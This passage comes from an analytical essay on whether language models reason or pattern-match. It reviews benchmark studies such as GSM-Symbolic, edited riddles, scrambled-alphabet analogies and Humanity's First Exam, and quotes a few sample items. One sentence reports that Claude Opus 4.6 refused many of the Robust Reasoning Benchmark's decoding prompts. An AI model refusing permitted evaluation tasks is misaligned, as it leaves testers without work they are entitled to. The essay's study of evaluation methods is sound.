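The versions with extra clauses are harder by design, so some loss of accuracy is expected. Mirzadeh and colleagues base their argument on how fast accuracy falls. Gemma2-27b-it scored 90.2% with one clause fewer than the standard version. It then lost 2% of its correct answers at the first added clause, 9% at the next and 21% at the last. If each clause added one step, which Mirzadeh and colleagues note isn't always the case, a solver equally likely to make a mistake at each step would lose about the same proportion each time. They infer that finding a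 matching pattern gets much harder as problems grow. But o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, stayed between 92.7% and 95.4% throughout, so this part of the argument did not apply to it even in 2024.

Some entries for the smaller models look wrong. The full results list seven models in both a base form, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned form, which has been trained further to follow requests. In five of the seven pairs, both forms have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the standard edited questions. Both forms of Llama3-8b have an average of 74.6% and a standard deviation of 2.94, although the base form got 61.0% of the original questions right and the tuned form 74.0%. Both forms of Gemma-7b average 25.6%, although they got 50.0% and 33.0% on the originals. The other identical pairs are Gemma2b, Gemma2-2b and Gemma2-9b. The two forms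 differ in both Mistral pairs, as one would expect.

Matches like these are very unlikely to be coincidence. Most likely, one set of results appears in both rows. If the figures were correct, new names and numbers would have raised the accuracy of the base Llama3-8b by 13.6 points and halved the accuracy of the base Gemma-7b. The drops for up to ten of the 25 models are therefore unreliable. None of the models in the table above is affected.

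### Distractor clauses and examples that didn't help

For the best models of 2024, the case for pattern matching depends mainly on how much accuracy falls when a distractor clause is added. Changing the names and numbers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.1 points, and adding a distractor clause lowered it by another 31.8. For o1-preview, the same two changes lowered accuracy by 3.3 points and another 15.3.

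One of o1-preview's mistakes is hard to excuse. Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a ream of paper at $19, all at today's prices. The question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off every price and got $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that models turned any mention of a discount into a multiplication, whatever the context. They suggest this happens because similar statements in the training data usually did call for an operation.

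Other clauses in GSM-NoOp are more open to dispute, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found a much smaller drop after removing questions that might be ambiguous.

A defender of the models could say that they had simply never met questions with useless information in them, or didn't know that the tester wanted them to ignore it. Worked examples should fix either problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried two kinds:

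- **The same question, solved eight times.** The examples used different names and numbers and had no distractor clause. The model saw the full solution eight times and then had to solve one more version with the clause added.
- **Eight other questions with distractor clauses.** Each solution ignored the clause, so the examples showed what the tester wanted.

With solved copies of the same question, accuracy stayed within its usual variation for the main models tested. With the other questions, Llama-3-8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the weakness goes deeper than unfamiliarity and that better prompts won't remove it. The second experiment is more informative because it also weakens the explanation that the models misread the tester's intention.

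The first experiment is hard to explain with a simple version of the pattern-matching view. A pattern matcher should be able to use eight solved copies of a question, and some models with lower GSM8K scores did much better with the copies than without them. A supporter of the view can reply that the distractor clause resembles many other problems in the training data, and that in the stronger models this resemblance outweighed the eight examples, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

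Extra training gave a similar result. The researchers trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one added clause, made from templates that weren't in the test. The model improved slightly on such questions but got worse on those with two added clauses. The researchers took this as a sign that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one small model is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

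### Errors that fit the original question

A drop in accuracy doesn't show what the model did instead of reasoning. The evidence that it relied on remembered patterns is stronger when its wrong answer to the edited question would have been right for the original. Newer studies have looked for such errors, mostly with edits that change the correct answer.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected simple puzzles in Chinese and changed a phrase or so in each. In one puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart, drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the edited version, they drive in opposite directions and never meet. Yan and colleagues thought that models already coped well with new numbers, so they did not let the editors change only the numbers. This was a concession from supporters of the view, since changed numbers had been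 a main part of the case for it in 2024.

Yan and colleagues tested models on 158 pairs of text puzzles. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the edited versions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 86.5% and 22.7%. The models often gave the standard solution to the familiar puzzle. They might have treated the change as a misprint, so Yan and colleagues repeated the test with a notice that the problems were correct and should be read literally. This raised o1's score on the edited versions to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%. Treating changes as misprints can thus explain some of o1's errors but not most. Part of the gap comes from the choice of originals, because Yan and colleagues selected puzzles that leading models could solve.

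*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models on riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, so there is no trick, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. The researchers edited 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also gave six riddles to each of 100 adults.

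| | Real riddles | Edited riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The human participants found the edited riddles easier, so the edits had not made the questions harder in general. Of the models' errors on the edited riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

The researchers then tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asking for the rest word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain why memory helped with one version and hurt with the other, so this result is among the best evidence for the last step of the argument.

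One could object that a model is right to expect a trick, because riddles nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues answer that it doesn't matter whether one calls this pattern matching or sensible statistics, because the model still didn't check whether this riddle needed a trick. A more serious limit is that no model answered in thinking mode, in which it writes out long working before its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did far better than the rest, scoring 91% across both kinds of riddle.

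*MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar effect of memory on questions about documents. The study replaced the entities named in each document with made-up ones. All nine models did significantly worse when this changed the correct answer, but when the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5. This is roughly what one would expect if the models relied partly on what they remembered about the real entities.

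### The same argument in other tests

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the argument to medical exams. They replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions. They argued that the clinical problem was the same, so a model that reasoned through it should do equally well. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.9% to 42.6%. The two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had the smallest drops. But the new option may be harder to choose, because the solver has to reject every other option instead of recognizing a familiar answer.

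In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made even smaller edits to GSM8K problems. They replaced names or rewrote numbers in another format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip only when a model got the original right and the edit wrong, and found flips in 28.8% to 45.1% of pairs. But they tested only three models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their 63.1% flip rate for Mistral-7B after number rewriting is also hard to believe, because the model would have to have solved at least that share of the original problems. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' study, the instruction-tuned versions before and after it solved 42% and 56%.

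Leading models have done much better under far more drastic changes. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, share the premise that a solver who understands a problem should still be able to solve it when it is presented differently. They took problems from the hard mathematics competition AIME and reversed the words, wrote the text into grids or mixed two problems together, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

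These results count in favour of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the standard of the original argument. But a model that decoded the text could still have recognized the problem and recalled its answer, because the problems, from 2024 and 2025, were public and their answers stayed the same.

### Who holds the view now

In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (2024), Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of current AI, welcomed GSM-Symbolic as support for an argument he had made since 1998. He argues that neural networks do not reliably extend what they learn from examples to unfamiliar cases. He thinks they need to be combined with symbol manipulation, in which a program applies rules to variables as algebra does. A rule that subtracts b from a works for any a and b, so it still works when the names and numbers in a problem change. He also notes that Robin Jia and Percy Liang found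 in 2017 that distracting sentences misled language systems.

Marcus still holds this view, but most of his newer evidence concerns larger problems rather than small edits. In 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on some puzzles. Marcus discussed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, as another case of the weakness he had long described. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he cited a Tufts University study of models that control robots. The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, with a few rings but not with more.

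Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, holds a milder version of this view. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he describes what reasoning models do as "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, the steps a model writes out help it retrieve a good answer, much as mumbling can help a person remember something, but they need not show how the model reached that answer. His group found that a model did no worse on a formal reasoning task when incorrect or irrelevant steps replaced the correct ones.

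Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that Apple's 2025 results were wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

The definition of reasoning that Mirzadeh and colleagues started from in 2024 is also harder to use against newer models. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The goal was novel, since nobody had a solution that the model could have remembered. Kambhampati accepts the result and proposes that models stitch together steps they have seen, in fields where one can check the outcome. Under the 2024 definition, copying familiar steps would still not count as reasoning, even if the result were new.

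People might not always meet that standard. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people also rely on pattern matching when they reason about everyday causes and effects, because such problems are too open-ended for one abstract method. The best models in that study did better than people. If this argument is right, a failure after an edit distinguishes models from people only where people do better on the same items, as they did on the edited riddles.

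## The view that the drop can come from the test

When a model solves Ana's problem but fails an edited version, the cause may be something other than its reasoning. The model may have read the question differently from how the tester meant it, made an arithmetic error or given the answer in a form that the tester doesn't accept. On the second view, a drop in accuracy is evidence about reasoning only after the tester has ruled out these other causes.

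Small errors in the other steps can add up to a large drop. Suppose an edit forces a model to look up eight letters in an unfamiliar list, and the model looks up each one correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all eight right about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Its accuracy could fall from nearly 100% to 43% even though it understood every question.

One can hold this view without believing that the model reasons well. A model may score low because it can't reason or because it fails at some other part of the task, so the tester needs more evidence to tell which.

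### Four rival explanations

At least four explanations compete with pattern matching, and each predicts something that pattern matching alone does not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The edited item is ambiguous | Careful people also disagree about the answer, and the model's "wrong" answers fit another sensible reading |
| The edit added a harder side task, such as counting | The model fails the side task when it has nothing else to do, and recovers when it has a tool for it |
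| The model makes ordinary errors | Answers change in both directions, and repeated attempts at one question can give different results |
| The format is unfamiliar | Clear instructions or a few practice items restore the score, even if they don't show how to solve the edited item |

If a model relies on pattern matching, it should fail on questions that people find clear, giving answers that would have been right for the original item. It should still fail when it gets help with side tasks.

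By these standards, the edited riddles of Fascendini and colleagues are good evidence for pattern matching. People solved most of them, so ambiguity is an unlikely cause of the models' errors, and the side task of counting three days on from Friday is easy. GSM-Symbolic is more open to other explanations, since some of its distractor clauses may be ambiguous and its larger numbers may cause arithmetic errors. Unfamiliar format is a weaker explanation for its results, because every prompt included eight solved problems.

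### Competence and performance

Psychologists face the same difficulty with infants and animals. They distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

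Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish competence from performance when they compare people with machines. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect it to fall and can't yet control their hands well.

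A fairer test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees that live among English speakers never learn to talk, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that he lacked the competence for language.

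Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair, two of which can be illustrated with programs that recognize images. One is to give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a program label a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the program, the changes needed to fool it made the cat look doglike to people too. Another is to give people the machine's limits. Some programs, which have to pick labels from a fixed list, give meaningless patterns names such as "crossword puzzle". People who had to pick from the same kind of list agreed with the programs more often than chance.

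The remaining way to compare people and programs fairly is to fit the task to each. People can recognize a small patch of a picture down to a certain size, below which they suddenly fail. Programs seemed to fail gradually when researchers tested them on patches chosen to suit people, but they also failed suddenly when the patches were chosen to suit programs.

Language models have limits of their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't reply in the format a test requires. It suggests looking instead at the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, which may show that it has the ability being tested. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers doubt that a model's success shows competence, but are much less careful about concluding from a failure that competence is missing.

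### The same practice for people and models

People in experiments usually get instructions and practice, while models often get neither. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Earlier research had compared people and models on sentences with one clause inside another. A sentence of the hardest kind might begin "The doctors that the cyclist by the trees". The next word should be "visits", to agree with "cyclist", although the other two nouns are plural. Even GPT-3 did no better than chance on these sentences. People seemed to do better, but they had first completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer.

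Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, much less help than that. He put two or eight grammatical sentences with different vocabulary before each question. Without them, Chinchilla did worse than chance on two kinds of test sentence. With two, both simpler than the test items, it made fewer errors than people on every kind. With eight, its error rate was below 10% on every kind.

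The examples might have taught Chinchilla the structure being tested. To check, Lampinen used eight sentences without nested clauses as examples, and Chinchilla still did better than people on the hardest kind of test sentence. He concluded that the examples mainly showed the model that the text should be grammatical, which is not a safe assumption about text from the internet.

He also looked again at the human results. After their practice, people didn't clearly do better than chance when they first saw the hardest sentences. There were only 55 participants, and the comparison with models is also imperfect because the people looked for errors in Italian sentences while Chinchilla continued English ones. Still, differences in preparation explain at least part of the original gap between people and models.

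### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute over letter-string analogies raises the same questions about fairness. In these puzzles, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say i j k l should become i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the students, and it tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle as they did. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in large language models without direct training.

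The puzzles appear on many websites, so GPT-3 might have learned from similar ones. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried to rule this out by scrambling the alphabet and making the letters move two places instead of one. They followed a method from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which changes the usual conditions of a task but keeps the general procedure for solving it. A model that has learned the procedure should do about as well under the new conditions, while one that depends on the usual conditions should do worse.

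Here is one of their items:

- Alphabet (in groups of five for easier reading): xylkw bfztn jrqah vgmuo pdics e
- Example: x y l k → x y l b
- Question: t n j r → ?

In this alphabet, b comes two places after k. The letter two places after r is a, so the answer is t n j a.

GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of the items right on four of the six puzzle types. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting letters, neither of which requires a new letter from the alphabet. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did well throughout. But the scrambled alphabet can't have caused the whole drop, because GPT-3 also did worse on most types when only the size of the step changed. The students also had an advantage because they saw an example problem that introduced the new alphabet.

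Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test with 263 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) tested children as well as adults, and the models also did poorly compared with people when the alphabet was unfamiliar. The contrast was weaker on Lewis and Mitchell's hardest puzzles, where people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%, whatever the alphabet.

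Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models understood the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous one correctly in 97% of cases where the scrambling had moved one of the letters. GPT-4's errors are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding the new order.

Some items have more than one defensible answer. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w in the alphabet above. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, which is wrong according to the answer key.

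Ambiguity explains little of the gap, though. In a sample of errors on the simplest puzzles, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's wrong answers and 22% of GPT-4's followed a valid alternative rule. If those answers counted as correct, people's score would rise to roughly 85% and GPT-4's to roughly 57%. Some of the models' other errors look more like pattern matching, such as following the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the question, which very few people did.

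### Is counting part of the reasoning?

The original researchers argued that the drop might instead show only that GPT-4 couldn't count. To solve a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet, they said, a model has to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and language models were known to count badly.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% of the items right. With code, it was about as accurate as the people they tested. When told not to use code, the same version got 22.5% right. GPT-4 did slightly better when it wrote out its reasoning without code, but still worse than people. They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, and it was right only 10.8% of the time.

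An earlier version of the paper has a more detailed example of the same effect. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) gave GPT-4 ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on. In nine, it assumed a step of one without running code to measure it, and got the answer wrong. It ran the code in the tenth and answered correctly. The researchers also got nearly identical results with a newly scrambled alphabet, so GPT-4 was probably not remembering answers to Hodel and West's published items.

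Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that these puzzles require counting. A solver needs to know only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided, not that b is the sixth letter. Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter designed the original puzzles to avoid arithmetic on letters. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that code helped less with sorting and with replacing a letter that breaks the sequence, where numbers are less useful.

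For one-step puzzles, their objection is partly convincing. GPT-4 could name the next letter when asked, so it didn't need letter positions for that. But the solver also has to notice, without being told, that the letter in the example moved to the next place, and the check on single letters didn't test this. Two-step puzzles require at least a little counting, and both GPT-4 and people did worse on them than on one-step puzzles, as expected if counting was part of the difficulty.

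The code converts the item above into positions: 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 6, followed by 9 10 11 12 → ?. A critic can say that this turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one, which GPT-4 could then solve by matching patterns. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve new problems by putting them into a more familiar form, and that GPT-4 did so without instructions. The two sides disagree about what the test should measure. If it should measure whether a model can find a rule and apply it, counting is a side task and the code is fair help, but if it should measure whether a model can use the idea of "next" in an order it has never seen, the code does much of the task being tested.

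Counting is a less likely explanation for another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used puzzles in which digits fill a three-by-three grid and the solver supplies the missing one. The missing digit had always been in the bottom right corner, and they moved it to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions, so it seems to have understood the layout. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's. On this evidence, GPT-4 depended on the usual position of the gap but not on the digits themselves.

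### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the same kind of scrambled-alphabet puzzles, with 600 items for each step size. They mention no tool for running code in their description of the test. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Model | One-step items | Two-step items |
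|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

The people Webb and colleagues tested got 51.5% of the two-step items right, and all the models except GLM-5.3 did better. GPT-5.4 made so few errors that there is hardly any drop to explain, though it scored only 89.3% on one-step items at the lowest reasoning effort.

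GPT-5.4's score doesn't show why GPT-3 and GPT-4 failed. Newer models can write out long reasoning, which should help them both count and find a rule. Long and colleagues also used a single scrambled alphabet, and researchers have published items like these since 2023, so the newer models may have been trained on similar ones. If so, that training wasn't enough for most of them to solve every type of problem.

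The models often did worst on puzzles that require replacing a letter that breaks the sequence. On the two-step versions, Kimi-K3 got 48% right, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. Some of these answers may have been marked wrong because the answer key was too narrow. In the 2024 experiment with code, all ten of GPT-4's wrong answers to such puzzles followed a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and didn't sort the errors by type, so their scores can't show how often this happened.

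### Could any result count against a model?

A critic can object that this view makes it impossible for a model to fail. If the score is low, the model's defenders can blame an unclear question, hard counting or a strange format, and they can find a new excuse for the next test. Lampinen notes that critics have long made a similar complaint, that claims of competence are practically impossible to disprove.

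Defenders can meet the objection by stating in advance what their explanation predicts. In the dispute over letter strings, for example, Hodel and West showed Webb their GPT-3 results before they tested people, and he expected that people would also find the edited puzzles much harder. His prediction could be tested, and Hodel and West's students did well, contrary to what he expected.

Later results make that outcome less clear. Webb and colleagues gave the same two-step items to people recruited online, who got only about half right. Those participants had seen an example problem in advance, but not one in the scrambled alphabet. The differences in preparation and between students and online participants may both have affected the scores.

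The counting explanation came after GPT-3 and GPT-4 had failed, but it led to new predictions: GPT-4 should have trouble measuring the distance between letters, a tool for counting should improve its score, and the improvement should vanish without the tool. All three predictions were correct. If the tool had made no difference, Webb and colleagues would have had to give up the explanation or find another reason for the failure.

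Some explanations that blame the test fail when checked. The misprint explanation mostly failed such a check when Yan and colleagues told models to read the puzzles literally. Firestone also accepts that some failures are real. In one study, nine image-recognition networks performed at or barely above chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. The shapes were clear, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so none of his three remedies would have helped. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million.

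The pattern-matching view also becomes impossible to disprove if its supporters attribute every success to the training data. Hodel and West want proof that neither the test problems nor variations of them were in that data, but they admit this is nearly impossible to get.

In the apple problem, a tester can check both explanations by giving the model a calculator. Suppose the model gets "Ana has 46 apples and gives 18 to Ben" wrong without one. If it only has trouble with subtraction, it should enter 46 − 18 and get 28. If it enters 46 + 18, it has chosen the wrong operation, and trouble with arithmetic can't explain that error.

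## The view that edits measure reliability

The third view is that a model whose answers change after harmless edits is unreliable, and that this matters to its users whether or not the model reasons. Someone who asks a language model how many apples Ana has left may not care whether a wrong answer came from a subtraction error or a partly memorized solution, because both do the same harm.

This claim isn't about causes, so a test of it doesn't have to isolate one. The tester can therefore use edits that change more than the feature under test.

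The edited question must still have the intended answer, since a wrong answer key can make a reliable model look unreliable. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of medical advice, where rewriting a case can change the medical facts as well as the wording. Changing the patient's sex, for example, makes some diseases more or less likely. The researchers repeated their analysis on only those cases where most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. The models' accuracy still fell, in most comparisons by nearly as much as before. The check isn't perfect, because some clinicians can change their minds without changing the majority verdict, but it makes changed medical facts an unlikely explanation for most of the drop.

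The condition about natural wording also changes. The questions must now resemble those that users ask. A question full of typing errors meets this condition better than a well-written riddle about a cowboy's horse, because users often make typing errors and rarely ask such riddles.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published the most direct test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. Kelly and colleagues wrote easy questions and checked whether 18 models could answer them correctly every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

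The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Most families include images, and 57 use only text.

Kelly and colleagues collected social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions that tested the same skills. Each seed question had to test a single skill, be easy to explain and need no special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts, and Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters had to answer it correctly.

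Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are right. Pass@4 gives credit if at least one of four attempts is right, while pass⁴ requires all four to be right. The exam's main measure, family pass⁴, applies the stricter rule to a whole family. A model has to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers. If q₁ to q₄ are its chances of getting each question right on one attempt, its expected score for the family is

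q₁⁴ × q₂⁴ × q₃⁴ × q₄⁴

and its overall score is the average over all 136 families.

Each model answered every question six times. The usual way to estimate pass⁴ from six attempts is to take every set of four and find the share in which all four answers are right. A question then gets full credit for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The published scores seem to include partial credit of this kind, since 92.4% of 136 is not a whole number of families. If so, a single mistake in a family's 24 answers reduces the model's credit for that family by two thirds.

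The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and all five solved every family at least once. On family pass⁴ they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Every model solved more families at least once than it solved every time, and the difference was 7.6 percentage points at its smallest and 80.1 at its largest.

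### Small errors multiplied

Some of that gap is bound to appear, because small error rates compound. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and 16 only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). Compounding alone could therefore produce a wider gap than the top models showed. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single attempts right, which would give a family score of 70% if its errors were independent, but its actual family score was 92.4%.

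The errors of the top models must therefore cluster in certain questions or families. The table shows how much this clustering matters for a model with 97% accuracy.

| Where the errors fall | Family pass⁴ |
|---|---|
| At random across all answers | 61% |
| Always on the same questions, scattered across families | 89% |
| Always on the same whole families | 97% |

The top five models' average of 85.8% is closest to the second pattern. A model with that pattern would be highly sensitive to edits, since it would fail one version of a question every time and get the other versions right. But a different mixture could produce nearly the same score. If 15% of the families were hard, and the model randomly got a fifth of its answers in them wrong, its accuracy would be 97% and its family score about 85%. A tester would need the results for each question to tell these cases apart.

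Users can reduce random errors by asking a question several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

The exam does not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues left out questions that all five models in their panel answered correctly on every attempt. The panel made 20 attempts at each candidate question. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance of failure, a question would have a 46% chance of causing at least one error and passing this filter. The exam probably contains some questions that are hard for models and others that one model missed by chance.

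This selection might also affect the ranking. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models had more chances of being selected. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, this would favour OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. The size of any such effect is unknown. The same danger led Gardner and colleagues to advise against checking a model's answers while writing edits.

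The human check also has limits. According to Faisal, the raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, less often than the best models. If that average covers the final seeds, one of the four raters got the answer wrong on about 37% of them. Some of those errors were probably careless, but others may be due to unclear questions. Checking a seed also can't reveal a fault that appears only in a variant.

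Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The headline scores are therefore a poor guide to the models' reliability on written problems like Ana's.

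### Separating difficulty from wording

Family pass⁴ combines the difficulty of a question with a model's sensitivity to how the tester presents it. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separated the two. They made a grid with a row for each question and a column for each version of it, and entered 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then split the variance, a measure of how much the entries differ, into two parts:

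Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

Y is an entry in the grid, D is the question and P is the version. E is an average and Var is a variance. The first part is the variance of the questions' average scores, which reflects differences in difficulty. The second is the average variance between versions of the same question, which reflects sensitivity to wording. A model's brittleness score is the second part divided by the total variance.

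For example, suppose a model answers three questions in four versions each. It gets the first right in every version, the second in two versions and the third in none. The average scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 1/6. Only the second question's score varies between versions, with a variance of 1/4, so the average variance between versions over the three questions is 1/12. The total variance is 1/4, and a third of it comes from wording.

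Romanou and colleagues applied 15 kinds of edits, including typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, to six multiple-choice benchmarks. Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus.

A score of one half can sound worse than it is. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the remaining question correctly in half of its versions. Its accuracy is 99.5%, but about half of the variance in its results comes from wording, because the total variance is so small.

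High sensitivity to wording can also come from guessing. Wording explained more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models were about equally competent on these two benchmarks, so they differed mainly in their sensitivity to wording. But the open models averaged only 47% to 63% across the six benchmarks before any edits, and a model that doesn't know an answer may choose a different option whenever the wording changes.

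The formula also assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same text. That is reasonable for the open models, because the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the options. GPT-5's answers may vary between runs, and the formula would count any such variation as sensitivity to wording.

The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. Averaged over all the edits, accuracy fell by 4.0 points for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Claude 4.5 Opus. With typos alone, it fell by 9.3 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for Claude. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in this test, so it might do better with its normal settings. When Claude wrote out its reasoning, its average drop under three of the most damaging edits shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

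One of those three edits deleted stopwords, common words such as "the" and "of". Many standard stopword lists also include "not" and "before", and deleting either could change the correct answer. The researchers used automated tests to guard against changes in meaning, and a separate model rated the edited questions as very similar to the originals, with an average score of 0.962 out of 1. Even with an average that high, some questions could have lost an important word.

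### What edits do to rankings

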